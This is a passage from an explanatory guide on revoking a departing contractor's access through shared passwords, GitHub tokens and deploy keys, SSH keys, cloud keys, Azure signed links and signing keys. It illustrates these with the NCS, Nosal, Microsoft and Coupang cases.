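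The monthly workload is the number of shared secrets each departing contractor knows, times the number of departures, times the number of people and programs that use each secret. Suppose three contractors leave each month on different days, each knows eight shared passwords, and four remaining people and one scheduled job use each password. The client then has to change passwords 8 × 3 = 24 times a month and make 24 × 5 = 120 updates, which takes 20 hours at ten minutes per update. If the contractors had used personal accounts, an administrator would have closed 24 accounts and nobody else would have had to do anything.

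The client can save time by rotating in batches. If all three contractors know the same eight passwords, one round at the end of the month takes 40 updates, or less than seven hours. But a contractor who left on the second has working passwords for about four more weeks.

Mistakes make changing a shared password more disruptive. For *Normal and Easy* (2019), Song, Faklaris and colleagues surveyed US workers about the accounts they share. One worker described a manager who changed the team's logins and forgot to enter them in the shared spreadsheet, so nobody could contact customers until the manager came in the next day. Another used an account that locked everyone out after three wrong attempts. A forgotten scheduled job that keeps trying the old password can trigger the same kind of lockout.

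### Why people share accounts anyway

Sometimes a team has little choice but to share an account. A server or network device may come with a single built-in administrator account, and a vendor's portal may allow one login per customer, like the data vendor's portal in the invented example. Many web tools charge for each user, and one worker at an educational organisation told Song and colleagues that it could not afford several accounts on a design website. Sharing also saves time, since a manager who needs a contractor to start this afternoon can send a password in seconds, while a new account may take days to approve.

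Song and colleagues ran two surveys in 2018, recruiting people through websites that pay for small online tasks. In the first, 98 workers answered open questions about how and why they shared accounts. In the second, 288 people picked the accounts they shared with colleagues from a list of 498. Each then described up to three of those accounts in detail, for a total of 814 descriptions. They shared a mean of 11.4 accounts and a median of 10.

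That average covers only people who share accounts, since every participant in the second survey shared at least one. It also overstates the number of passwords, because the researchers counted services such as Gmail and YouTube separately even when one login opens both. For a broader estimate, they cite a SurveyMonkey poll in which 34 per cent of 1,507 US adults reported sharing passwords or accounts with co-workers.

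Saving money was a reason for sharing only 18 per cent of the 814 accounts. Participants could give several reasons, and the most common, at 49 per cent, was to have a central place for work and information. Official accounts that several people managed, such as a company's Facebook page, made up 40 per cent, and 24 per cent were shared for temporary or emergency access. Cheaper licences would therefore prevent only some of the sharing. A team that wants customers to see one company identity may prefer a single login even when separate ones are free.

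Wang, Faklaris and colleagues (2022), in *It's Problematic but I'm not Concerned*, interviewed 23 people at a US university, 17 of whom shared accounts. Most saw little risk in sharing and put their research or other duties ahead of security. Some groups shared accounts to cope with turnover among student workers. An account that belongs to no one person keeps running when a student leaves, which is convenient for the group, but the departure also doesn't prompt anyone to close it. The interviews cover a single university, but their findings match those of the earlier surveys, in which people who shared accounts tended to regard it as ordinary teamwork.

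### When someone who knows the password leaves

Song and colleagues also asked what happened to shared accounts when a colleague left, but did not report contractors separately. The most common response was to change the password (42 per cent), while 19 per cent said they had done nothing. Some of these trusted the person or thought the account unimportant. Others wanted a former colleague to keep using it, in one case for online courses. One worker said the company paid for whatever people ordered through its Amazon account, so the team didn't much care who had access.

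Changing a shared password may not keep out someone who has left the team. For 5 per cent of the accounts, the team generated each password from a formula. One transport worker's team changed its password every two weeks using a formula based on the date, so nobody had to send it round. Anyone who leaves such a team can work out every later password until the team changes the formula. Other teams wrote the new password on a board or in a shared file, which doesn't keep out a former member who can still see it.

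Teams also reuse passwords. *Understanding How People Share Passwords*, a survey of 300 US adults that was not limited to workplaces, found that reuse was common among a group's shared accounts. Almost a third of participants had used a personal password, or a variant of one, on a shared account. A contractor who learns one tool's password may therefore also know another tool's password, which nobody thinks to change, or be able to guess a colleague's personal password.

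### Second factors and recovery addresses

A second factor is an extra proof of identity after the password, often a code sent to a phone. It can protect a shared account from a former contractor who knows the password but no longer gets the codes. Only 13 per cent of the accounts in Song and colleagues' second survey had one. Workers in the first survey complained about waiting for whoever had the phone.

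If login codes go to the contractor's phone, the contractor can still receive them after the last day, and the team may be unable to log in without asking for one. Some teams avoid having to ask by setting up an authenticator app, which calculates codes from a stored secret, on several phones. The app on a former contractor's phone keeps producing valid codes after the password changes, so the client has to replace the secret as well.

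Password resets cause similar trouble. One worker told Song and colleagues that former employers were still asking years later for the passwords to social media accounts the worker had set up with a personal email address. In another case, an employee who left on bad terms changed several passwords and the recovery address, and the company took some time to recover the accounts. When a contractor leaves, the client should check the recovery email address and phone number before changing the password, because otherwise the contractor can request a reset.

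### The NCS case

Kandula Nagaraju was an employee of NCS, a Singapore IT company. From November 2021 to October 2022, he was on a 20-member team that managed a system of about 180 virtual servers for testing new software. NCS dismissed him for poor performance, and his last day was 16 November 2022. CNA's *Fired employee accessed company's computer test system and deleted servers* (2024) gives the rest of the timeline, based on court documents.

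Nagaraju returned to India and, between 6 and 17 January 2023, logged in to the test system six times with administrator credentials. In February he came back to Singapore for a new job and logged in once more. During those two months he wrote scripts and tested whether they could delete the servers. He logged in 13 times in March, and on 18 and 19 March he ran a script that deleted all 180 servers one by one. His former team found the system unreachable the next day. NCS put its loss at S$917,832, and in June 2024 a court sentenced Nagaraju to two years and eight months in prison.

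It is unclear whether he used a shared login or a personal one. CNA refers to "the administrator login credentials", which suggests a single login for the team but doesn't establish it. In a statement carried by Cybersecurity Asia, NCS blamed "human oversight" in running the test environment and said it had not ended his access there immediately after he left. That could mean nobody disabled his personal account or nobody changed a password that 20 people knew. Boris Cipot, a security engineer quoted in Information Age's *Fired IT worker jailed for deleting servers*, spoke of an employee with an "admin account", but he was commenting from outside the company.

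An administrator could have closed the account in minutes without affecting anyone else if it was personal, but if the password was shared, NCS would have had to give a new one to the other 19 members of the team. NCS had four months to do either before the deletions. NCS described the system as standalone and free of sensitive information, which may be why nobody gave it much attention. The size of the loss is a reason to include test systems in the departure checklist even when they hold nothing secret.

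### Tracing who used a shared account

A system's log normally records which account took each action, so when 20 people share an account, any of them could be responsible. A retail worker told Song and colleagues that someone had entered wrong information in a shared financial account and that the company could not find out who. When the log can't identify the person, investigators have to rely on other evidence. In the NCS case, the company gave the police several IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, and the police found the deletion script on Nagaraju's laptop.

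An IP address alone can point to the wrong person. In February, Nagaraju logged in over the home wifi of a former NCS colleague with whom he was renting a room. If the team shared its login, the log entry and IP address would have matched the colleague just as well.

Borrowing a colleague's personal password is worse for the log, because the entry names the colleague instead of the person who used the account. This happened at Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and the resulting case produced the leading US ruling on using another person's password after losing one's own access.

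### United States v. Nosal

David Nosal, a regional director at Korn/Ferry, announced in 2004 that he was leaving, then agreed to stay for another year as a contractor to finish some open searches. The company revoked his computer access on 8 December 2004 but let him ask its employees for research help. Meanwhile, he was secretly setting up a competing firm with colleagues. Two of them, Becky Christian and Mark Jacobson, left Korn/Ferry in 2005 and lost their access too.

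The new firm needed Searcher, Korn/Ferry's database of more than a million executives. Nosal's former assistant had stayed at Korn/Ferry at his request, and she lent the others her password. Christian used it in April and July 2005, and Jacobson used it later in July to download information on 2,400 executives. None of this was for Nosal's remaining contract work. An anonymous email about his business had prompted Korn/Ferry to begin investigating in March.

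A jury convicted Nosal of trade secret theft and of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the convictions 2–1. In *United States v. Nosal*, Judge McKeown (2016) held that a former employee whose access the company had expressly revoked acted "without authorization" when he or his associates used a current employee's login to get in. The assistant whose login they used could not give them permission, because only Korn/Ferry controlled access to its computers.

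McKeown stressed that Nosal had received clear notice after a long negotiation, and left cases with "a less stark revocation" undecided. One such case might be a contractor whose end date passed without any notice and who still knows a shared password.

In his dissent in *United States v. Nosal*, Reinhardt argued that either the computer's owner or a legitimate account holder can grant permission, much as a houseguest can invite someone in. He feared that the majority's reading would make criminals of millions of people who share passwords harmlessly. His examples included a husband who lets his wife pay a bill through his bank account against the bank's rules, and a retired employee who borrows a former colleague's password to find a file the company needs.

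McKeown answered that the charge against Nosal required an intent to defraud, which someone printing a spouse's boarding pass does not have. But another part of the same Act uses the words "without authorization" and does not require that intent. Reinhardt pointed out that the court's definition would apply there too, and the majority never explained how it would exclude harmless sharing.

### How Van Buren bears on shared passwords

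Five years later, the US Supreme Court considered a different phrase in the Act, "exceeds authorized access". A police sergeant had used his own valid login to look up a number plate for money. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Barrett (2021) held that he had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. She described the test for both phrases as "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter the system, or a given part of it.

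The ruling did not overturn *Nosal*, and the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies do too. If only technical barriers count, a former contractor could argue that the gate is open because a shared password still works. Prosecutors could reply with McKeown's view that a password system is itself a technical barrier, and that someone the company has shut out cannot lawfully get past it by borrowing a password.

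A more recent case favours people who borrow passwords while still employed. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, a civil suit, an employee at home with COVID asked a colleague to log in as her to deal with an urgent task. Judge Ambro (2025), writing for the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, found that the two had broken company policy but not the CFAA. The colleague's access was authorized too, because she had the employee's credentials, according to the passage quoted in Business Law Today's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. This comes close to Reinhardt's position. However, the court limited its holding to "current employees", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, so the ruling doesn't protect someone who has left. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026).

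Because McKeown relied heavily on clear notice, a client in the United States should tell a departing contractor in writing that they may no longer use any login, including shared ones. The notice may help in court, but shared passwords will still work until someone changes them.

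## Personal access tokens and SSH keys

A personal access token or SSH key normally belongs to one person, so revoking it doesn't lock out a whole team the way changing a shared password does. But the client may not be able to revoke it, because contractors often create tokens and keys in their own accounts. The client's control depends on the site that issued the credential. GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, documents its rules in detail.

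GitHub keeps code in repositories, which are project folders with a history of every change. A client groups its repositories in an "organisation", and a large client may run several organisations under one "enterprise". Each has owners, who are administrators with full control.

### What GitHub issues and who can revoke it

GitHub offers two types of personal access token. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a classic token works on every repository its user can reach, across all the user's organisations. A fine-grained token works in one organisation at a time and can have narrower permissions. Applications that act for a user also hold tokens. A GitHub App, GitHub's newer type of application, can also act in its own name with an "installation token".

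If an organisation uses single sign-on (SSO), members must authorise each classic token or SSH key once before it works there. Owners can later revoke that authorisation, which blocks the credential in their organisation without deleting it. The table combines a GitHub reference list with the newer powers described in GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens*.

| Credential | Lifespan | Attached to | What an owner can see | What an owner can revoke |
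|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | The user decides, and can choose no end date | The user's account | The last few characters, if the user authorised it for SSO; otherwise nothing | Its SSO authorisation |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Up to a year, or no end date if the organisation allows that | The user's account | Each token that can reach the organisation, with its permissions | Its access to the organisation |
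| OAuth app token | No end date | The user's account | The app, but not the token | The app's access for everyone, or one user's SSO authorisations |
| GitHub App user token | Eight hours by default; a refresh token that lasts six months renews it | The user's account | The app, but not the token | The app's access for everyone, or one user's SSO authorisations |
| GitHub App installation token | One hour | The app's installation in the organisation | The app | The whole installation |
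| User SSH key | No end date | The user's account | The last few characters, if the user authorised it for SSO; otherwise nothing | Its SSO authorisation |
| Deploy key | No end date | One repository | Who added it and when someone last used it | The key itself |

Owners have the most control over fine-grained tokens, but revoking one may not end a contractor's access. Any SSH keys created with the token keep working, according to GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization*. A contractor who is still a member can also give the token access to the organisation again, although the client can require approval for that.

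GitHub added some of these powers only in 2026. In February it let enterprise owners revoke every user's SSO authorisations at once, but warned them to do so only in a major incident because it would break automated jobs. In June, GitHub's *Self-service credential revocation for incident response* (2026) introduced the option to do this for a single person, which is what a client needs when one contractor leaves. In August, GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) extended the same actions to owners of individual organisations. Clients that use neither SSO nor accounts of their own cannot use any of these powers.

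### When the account belongs to the contractor

A freelance engineer usually has one GitHub account and uses it for every client. A client that invites this account into its organisation controls only what the account can do there. According to GitHub's *SSH CA support for enterprise-owned user accounts* (2024), the enterprise does not own such accounts and cannot access their repositories.

An engineer who works for three clients may use one classic token for all of them. Each client can remove the engineer from its GitHub organisation or revoke the token's SSO authorisation, but only the engineer can delete the token from the account, because deleting it would stop the engineer's scripts at the other two clients. If the engineer stores the token on one client's server and someone steals it there, the thief can read the other clients' code too.

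A client that has the full text of the token is an exception, because anyone can submit a token to GitHub's revocation service without identifying themselves, and GitHub then revokes it everywhere. A client that finds a former contractor's token in a script on its own server can disable it this way, though doing so may break the contractor's work for someone else. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists personal access tokens and app tokens among the credentials the service accepts, but not SSH keys.

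A client that wants full control can use Enterprise Managed Users, in which its identity provider creates a separate GitHub account for each worker and the client owns these accounts. When a contractor leaves, the provider sends GitHub a request to suspend the account, and the contractor can no longer sign in. Owners can also delete all of that person's tokens and SSH keys, which they can't do with a personal account.

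Suspending a user does not delete their tokens and keys. According to GitHub's *Deprovisioning and reinstating users with SCIM*, these credentials work again if the client reinstates the account. Only a SCIM delete request removes them permanently, and Okta never sends one. This helps a contractor who returns every autumn, but if someone copied a key from the contractor's laptop in the summer, that copy works again too. The client can prevent this by deleting the credentials before it closes the account.

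### A contractor removed from the organisation

When a client removes a contractor from its enterprise, the contractor's tokens, SSH keys and app permissions can no longer reach the client's private repositories, according to GitHub's *How should I offboard users?*. The contractor can still sign in to a personal account, and the tokens still work for other clients. If the client adds the contractor back, the credentials regain access. Where the organisation uses SSO, the contractor may have to reauthorise each credential first, because removal also ends its authorisation.

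A contractor removed from one of a client's GitHub organisations may still be able to read some of that organisation's code. Members of any organisation in an enterprise can read all of the enterprise's repositories that are set to "internal". A contractor who leaves the research organisation but still belongs to the web team's organisation keeps access to the research organisation's internal repositories, as GitHub's *Removing a member from your organization* explains.

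Removing the contractor from every organisation also ends their access to internal repositories. But by default they stay in the enterprise as an "unaffiliated user" and keep any enterprise role that the client granted directly, and any licence for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. An owner can set GitHub to remove such users from the enterprise automatically, unless they are enterprise owners or billing managers.

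Removal also has no effect on code the contractor has already downloaded. If the client let the contractor's agency fork a private repository, which creates a linked copy, the agency decides who can open that fork, and the contractor may still be able to read it.

### A contractor disabled only at the identity provider

Some clients disable the contractor's central account but do nothing on GitHub. The contractor's browser session with the client's organisation then lasts up to 24 hours by default, after which GitHub requires a new login and the identity provider rejects it.

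Tokens and SSH keys never go through the single sign-on login. According to GitHub's *Authorizing a personal access token for use with single sign-on*, a token's authorisation ends when an owner revokes it, the user leaves the organisation, the token expires, or the user regenerates the token or edits its permissions. The page does not list disabling the central account as a way to end the authorisation.

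*Github Organisation* (User16952936220821148929, 2023), an Okta customer's October 2023 post on Okta's support forum, describes a company whose developers linked their own GitHub accounts to its single sign-on. The company did not use Okta to create or remove those accounts. In a test with one account, the personal access token still gave access to the GitHub organisation after the central account was gone. An Okta employee replied that this was "not the expected behaviour", but suggested that the lack of provisioning through Okta might be the cause.

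GitHub's current documentation, *About SCIM for organizations*, explains that without SCIM provisioning, authorised tokens still give access after a member's session has expired. An owner therefore has to remove the member from the organisation by hand.

With SCIM, disabling the central account automatically removes the member from the organisation, so their tokens lose access too. As in other applications, this can miss a contractor whom a manager invited directly. The connection also depends on an application that one GitHub user has authorised. If that user leaves the organisation, SCIM stops working, and contractors whose engagements end afterwards stay members until someone notices. GitHub recommends using a dedicated account for the connection.

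Managed accounts have a similar weakness. Okta's "Deactivate" button sends GitHub a request to suspend the user, but its "Suspend" button sends nothing. An administrator might well choose "Suspend" for a contractor whose contract could be extended, which would block new logins through Okta but probably leave the contractor's tokens and SSH keys working.

### A contractor left as an outside collaborator

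A client can also add a contractor to individual repositories without making them a member of the organisation. GitHub calls such a person an outside collaborator and, according to GitHub's *About authentication with single sign-on*, does not require them to use SSO. Disabling any central account the contractor has at the client therefore leaves their GitHub browser login, tokens and SSH keys working, with the permissions the client granted on each repository.

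Enterprise owners cannot remove outside collaborators in the enterprise's settings. According to GitHub's offboarding instructions, they have to remove the person from each repository instead. For a contractor who worked on 12 repositories, that means 12 removals, and the contractor keeps access to any repository the owner misses.

Many contractors are outside collaborators, whose tokens are also hard to find. GitHub lets outside collaborators use only classic tokens on an organisation's repositories, but owners can list only fine-grained tokens, the type that gives them the most control. Banning classic tokens would solve the problem, but it would also break any outside collaborator's scripts that depend on them.

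Clients with managed accounts have a better option in GitHub's "guest collaborator" role, which *Abilities of roles in an enterprise* describes as a role for vendors and contractors. The client's identity provider creates the guest's account and can close it, and the guest sees internal repositories only in organisations where they are a member.

### Deploy keys

A deploy key is an SSH key that gives a server access to one repository, usually to fetch the latest code. Someone adds the public half to the repository and keeps the private half on the server. GitHub attaches the key to the repository, so it keeps working after the client removes the person who added it, as GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* warns. The key has no expiry date.

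Suppose the engineer in the invented example had given the rented GPU server a deploy key to fetch the evaluation code. The client could remove the engineer from its organisation and revoke every personal token, and the server could still fetch each new version. The client has no account on that server, so to end this access it would have to delete the key from the repository.

Deploy keys are read-only by default, but anyone holding one with write access can do anything to the repository that an administrator can, which could include planting malicious code. People rarely protect the private key with a passphrase, so anyone who gets into the server where it is stored can usually copy it and use it elsewhere.

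GitHub deletes some deploy keys automatically. If a contractor's script added a key using a personal access token, deleting the token also deletes the key, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys*. Regenerating the token, which replaces its secret text, leaves the key in place. Keys added through the website stay until an administrator deletes them. GitHub records who added each key and when it was last used, so an administrator can find the ones a departing contractor added.

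Owners can also turn off deploy keys for a whole organisation, which disables all existing keys. GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy [GA]* (2024) announced that new organisations would start with deploy keys off, while existing ones would keep them on so that their servers did not break. An older client may therefore have years of accumulated keys. GitHub recommends replacing deploy keys with GitHub Apps, whose installation tokens last an hour. But the app also has a long-lived private key, and a contractor who copied it could keep requesting new tokens.

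### Removal after a year without use

GitHub automatically revokes personal access tokens and OAuth app tokens that have not been used for a year, and deletes user SSH keys after the same period of disuse. A key last used on 31 March 2026 would therefore remain on the account until the end of March 2027, and a thief who found it before then could restart the one-year period by using it once.

GitHub's inactivity rule removes only credentials that have gone a year without use. If a former contractor's home computer runs a nightly job that copies the client's code, the rule will not remove the job's key while the job keeps running. GitHub does not list the rule for deploy keys.

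An expiry date is more reliable because it applies whether or not anyone uses the token. By default, a fine-grained token can work with an organisation for at most 366 days, according to GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024). The client can set a shorter limit to match the usual length of its contracts. GitHub has no such limit for user SSH keys.

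An owner can check the audit log to find out whether a former contractor's credential is still active. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) describes log entries that identify the token or key used for an action by a hash, which does not reveal the secret. Owners can search for that hash to see what else the credential was used for.

### How a server checks an SSH key

Contractors also use SSH keys to log in to servers, where GitHub's rules do not apply. The hypothetical engineer's key works on two servers as well as the code-hosting site, so deleting it from the site would leave it working on both servers.

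On a typical Linux server, every user account can have a file called authorized_keys, with one public key on each line. Logging in works like this:

1. The engineer's laptop asks to log in to a particular account on the server and offers a public key.
2. The server looks for that key in the account's authorized_keys file.
3. If the key is there, the laptop uses the private key to sign data that is unique to this connection. The private key stays on the laptop.
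4. The server checks the signature against the public key and opens a session.

A server can check an SSH key without contacting the identity provider. Some servers also check whether the user's account is active in a central directory, so disabling that account blocks the login. This does not help if the contractor's key is authorized for a shared local account, such as "root", the administrator account on Linux. Changing the password doesn't help either, because key logins don't use it. Even the usual Linux command for locking a user's password can leave SSH key logins working.

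To remove the engineer, an administrator deletes the engineer's line from the file. Colleagues who log in to the same account have their own lines, so they can keep working. But any session the engineer has open continues until the administrator ends it.

### Why nobody has a full list of the keys

Finding every copy of a key can be harder than deleting the line that contains it. Anyone who can log in to an account can normally add a key to that account's file. A colleague might add the engineer's key to a third server during an urgent repair and tell nobody. If the team then saves that server as a template and starts 30 new ones from it, each new server will also have the key.

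SSH has no central register of authorized_keys files. A line in one of these files can end with a comment, such as the owner's name or email address, but the server ignores it, and it may be just "new laptop" or missing altogether. An administrator therefore has to search every account on every server for the key itself, including servers that were switched off during the last search. The files also don't show when someone last used a key, so the administrator has to check login records, which may go back only a few weeks.

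NIST's standard guide to the problem is *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (2015), by Ylonen, Turner, Scarfone and colleagues. They warned that organisations had largely ignored the security of access by SSH key. They were concerned that a user could add an extra key as a back door to avoid the controls on ordinary logins, and that an attacker who broke into one server could use private keys stored there to reach others. A contractor's leftover key on an unimportant test machine may therefore let an attacker reach a more important one.

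The guide recommends listing existing keys, removing unneeded ones and moving the authorized_keys files where ordinary users can't change them. Administrators can also restrict a key in that file, for example to certain source addresses or a single command. Newer versions of OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, also accept an expiry date for each key there. A client could set that date to the end of the contract, but only for the copies of the key it knows about.

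### Short-lived SSH certificates

An SSH certificate lets a contractor log in without a line for their key on every server. The client runs a certificate authority, a service with its own signing key, and configures each server to trust it. When a contractor needs access, the authority signs a certificate that contains their public key, the accounts they may log in to and an expiry time. The server then checks the signature and the expiry time.

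If the certificate authority requires a login through the identity provider to issue certificates, disabling the central account stops the contractor from getting new ones, but existing certificates work until they expire. For example, if a contractor gets a one-day certificate at 9 a.m. on Friday and the client disables the central account at 5 p.m., the certificate works for another 16 hours. As with access tokens, a shorter lifetime would reduce this gap, but people would have to renew their certificates more often and couldn't do so while the authority was down.

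GitHub accepts SSH certificates from enterprise clients. The example command in GitHub's *About SSH certificate authorities* creates a certificate that lasts a day, and GitHub warns that nobody can revoke a certificate once it has been issued. OpenSSH lets servers reject certificates on a revocation list, but an administrator has to get the list to every server, including any missing from the inventory.

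A GitHub organisation can also require members to use its certificates for Git, the program that fetches and updates code, instead of their own SSH keys and personal access tokens. GitHub's *SSH certificate requirement update* (2023) explains that this rule exempts OAuth apps and GitHub Apps, so a contractor's app permissions must still be handled separately.

For a client with two servers, deleting a contractor's key from each authorized_keys file by hand is probably easier than running a certificate authority. A certificate authority becomes more useful as servers and short contracts multiply, but it does not remove old keys. Most servers that accept certificates still read their authorized_keys files, and a contractor who logs in with a certificate can add a permanent key before the certificate expires. To prevent this, an administrator has to configure the servers to ignore those files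 or move them where the contractor cannot edit them.

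## Cloud keys, signed links and signing keys

Cloud access keys are usually easier to find than SSH keys because the cloud provider lists them, and an administrator can disable them individually. Signed storage links are harder to withdraw because the provider may have no record of them, and cancelling one may mean replacing a key that many other links depend on. The signing key a website uses to create login tokens is even harder to withdraw, since immediate replacement forces every customer to log in again.

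### Long-lived cloud keys

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, an administrator can create a "user" for a person or program and give it an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. A script uses the secret to sign each request. AWS checks the signature with its own copy of the secret, then looks up the user's permissions. It doesn't contact the client's identity provider, so the key keeps working after the client disables the contractor's central account. The key has no expiry date, and deleting the user's password doesn't affect it.

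Service accounts on Google Cloud can have similar keys. The contractor downloads a file containing a private key, and Google keeps the matching public key. A program signs a request with the private key to get an access token that normally lasts an hour, and it can repeat this for years. Google has blocked the creation of these keys by default in new organisations since May 2024, but older organisations may have many of them.

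Both providers allow several keys for the same user or service account, so replacing a cloud key need not lock anyone out the way changing a shared password often does. In the invented example, the administrator could create a second key, switch the nightly evaluations to it, check that they still run and only then disable the key the engineer copied. If something else breaks, the administrator can re-enable the old key while looking for the program that needed it.

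The difficult part is finding every program that uses the key. AWS shows when someone last used a key and for which service, but the most recent use could be by the nightly run or by the engineer's rented server. To tell them apart, the administrator has to search the activity logs for the addresses the requests came from.

After an administrator deletes a Google key, access tokens that a program has already obtained still work for a short time, until they expire. To cut off access sooner, the administrator has to disable the service account itself, which stops every program that uses it.

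### Service accounts that contractors create

Contractors who build data pipelines often need permission to create service accounts. A contractor might create one called "test-2", let it read the client's training data and download a key for it. The service account belongs to the client's cloud project, so it remains after the client removes the contractor, and it won't appear in a search for accounts in the contractor's name.

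Google's audit log records who created a service account, but keeps that entry for only 400 days. AWS's default event history covers 90 days. On a two-year contract, the record of an account created in the first month would be gone by the last day unless the client had stored the logs elsewhere.

A contractor can also add a key to an existing service account, which leaves the list of accounts unchanged. On AWS, someone with the right permission can create a key for a colleague's user, and the logs will then record anything done with that key under the colleague's name.

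The client should therefore search the logs for every account and key the contractor created, not just those in the contractor's name. Important jobs may now depend on some of them, so each one needs a new owner and a new key before anyone disables the old key.

### Temporary credentials

Temporary credentials avoid most of this work. On AWS, a contractor logs in through the client's identity provider and takes on a "role", which is a set of permissions. AWS then issues an access key that usually lasts between one and 12 hours. Once the client disables the contractor's central account, the contractor can't get another key.

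Like SSH certificates, credentials that AWS has already issued for a role keep working until they expire. An administrator can end them sooner by giving the role a rule that rejects every session begun before a certain time, but colleagues who use the same role then have to log in again.

Programs can often use temporary credentials too, through federation, so nobody has to store a permanent key. But someone with temporary credentials may have permission to create a permanent key, just as a contractor who logs in to a server with a short-lived SSH certificate may be able to add a permanent SSH key. Clients can prevent this by letting only a few administrators create keys.

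### How a signed storage link works

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the part of a signed storage link that grants access is called a shared access signature (SAS). It sets out which files the link covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires, followed by a signature. For links signed with an account key, the formula is

s = HMAC(k, m)

where m is the text of those terms, k is the secret key of the storage account and s is the signature. HMAC is a standard calculation that combines a secret with a text to produce a short code, which nobody can work out without the secret. When someone opens the link, Azure calculates s again from its own copy of k and compares the two. If the link's holder changes the expiry date in the address, m changes and the signature no longer matches.

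Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that when a user creates an "account SAS", a signed link that can cover a whole storage account, the browser downloads the account key and signs the link on the user's own computer. Azure keeps no list of these links and may have no record of one until someone uses it, so an administrator can't look one up and cancel it. Replacing the account key cancels the link, along with every other link signed with that key.

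Closing a contractor's account has no effect on such a link, because the link doesn't identify the person who created it. A contractor who has copied the account key can also sign new links after leaving. Azure gives each storage account two keys, so the client can move its programs to the other key before replacing the one the contractor knew. Everyone who received a link signed with the old key will need a new link.

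### The Microsoft case

Wiz, a cloud security company, found a link of this kind in June 2023 while scanning the internet for exposed storage. It was in a public GitHub repository where Microsoft's AI researchers shared image-recognition models. The researchers meant to share only the models, but the link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that one of its employees had shared the link, so this was not a contractor's mistake.

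The private data included backups of two people's work computers. In the backups, Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. According to Microsoft, the two people had already left the company. A client can therefore close a departed worker's account and still have backup copies of the passwords and keys that were on their computer. It is unclear whether any of the passwords or keys Wiz found still worked.

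Wiz reconstructed the link's history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The link first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | A new expiry date appears: 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft revokes the link |
| 7 July 2023 | Microsoft replaces the link on GitHub |
| 18 September 2023 | Wiz and Microsoft publish their accounts |

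The first link expired as intended, and a day later someone replaced it with one that would last 30 years. They must have created a new link rather than edited the old one, because the signature covers the expiry date. They probably wanted to stop the downloads from breaking again. The new link worked for more than 20 months before Microsoft revoked it.

Microsoft's scanner had already flagged the link in the repository, but the company's system wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

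The link also let anyone change or delete files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in a model for other researchers to download. Neither company reported that anyone did this. Microsoft concluded that no customer data was exposed and that customers were not at risk. Someone other than Wiz could still have read the backups, and Azure records the use of such links only if the client has turned on logging for that storage account.

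### What Azure offers now

Azure still supports the type of link that caused the exposure, and Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* lists two other types that are easier to control.

| Type of link | What signs it | Longest lifetime | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | The storage account's key | No limit | Replace the account key |
| Service SAS | The storage account's key | No limit | Delete the link's stored access policy, if it has one; otherwise replace the account key |
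| User delegation SAS | A temporary key obtained with a Microsoft Entra login | Seven days | Revoke the storage account's delegation keys |

A stored access policy is a record stored in Azure that a link can refer to. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* gives an example close to contract work, in which a company shares documents with outside vendors through links tied to a policy. When the engagement ends, the company deletes the policy, which disables those links and no others. Each storage container can have only five policies, so a client with many contractors can't give each one its own.

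Someone who has the account key can also sign a link that doesn't refer to the policy, so clients should keep the key from contractors wherever they can. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* recommends signing links with Entra credentials because an account key is easier to compromise. Clients can also make a storage account reject links signed with its account key, though Wiz points out that they have to do this separately for each storage account.

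Petri's *User-Bound User Delegation SAS in Azure Storage* describes a newer option, in public preview, that ties a link to one person's Entra identity. If a contractor forwards such a link, it won't work for the recipient. Most links still work for anyone who has them, and Microsoft advises setting them to expire within an hour.

### How a signing key can forge a login

A signed link opens some files in one storage account. A website's signing key is more dangerous because its holder can make valid login tokens for any customer. On a typical website, a login works like this:

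1. A customer enters a password, and the login server writes a short statement such as "customer 1001, valid until 6 p.m."
2. The login server computes a signature from the statement and the signing key. The statement and signature together form a token.
3. The customer's phone sends the token with each request.
4. The server that receives the request checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are valid, it shows customer 1001's pages.

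Someone with a copy of the key can skip step 1. They write "customer 1002, valid until 6 p.m." and compute the signature exactly as the login server would. The forged token passes the check in step 4 because it is mathematically no different from a real one. The forger doesn't need the customer's password or second factor, and the customer can't stop them by changing the password.

Closing the forger's own account doesn't help either, because the token names a customer. The website could detect a forged token by comparing it with a record of the tokens it had issued, but many sites avoid the extra check, as they do with introspection.

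The remedy is to replace the key. If servers keep accepting tokens signed with the old key until they expire, customers notice nothing, but a former developer can go on forging tokens in the meantime. If servers reject the old key at once, the forgery stops, but every customer has to log in again, which gives a shop with tens of millions of customers a good reason to delay the replacement.

### The Coupang case

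Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, didn't replace a signing key when one of its developers left. The developer, an employee rather than a contractor, had helped design and develop the company's login system. Coupang (2025) said he admitted taking the key while he still worked there.

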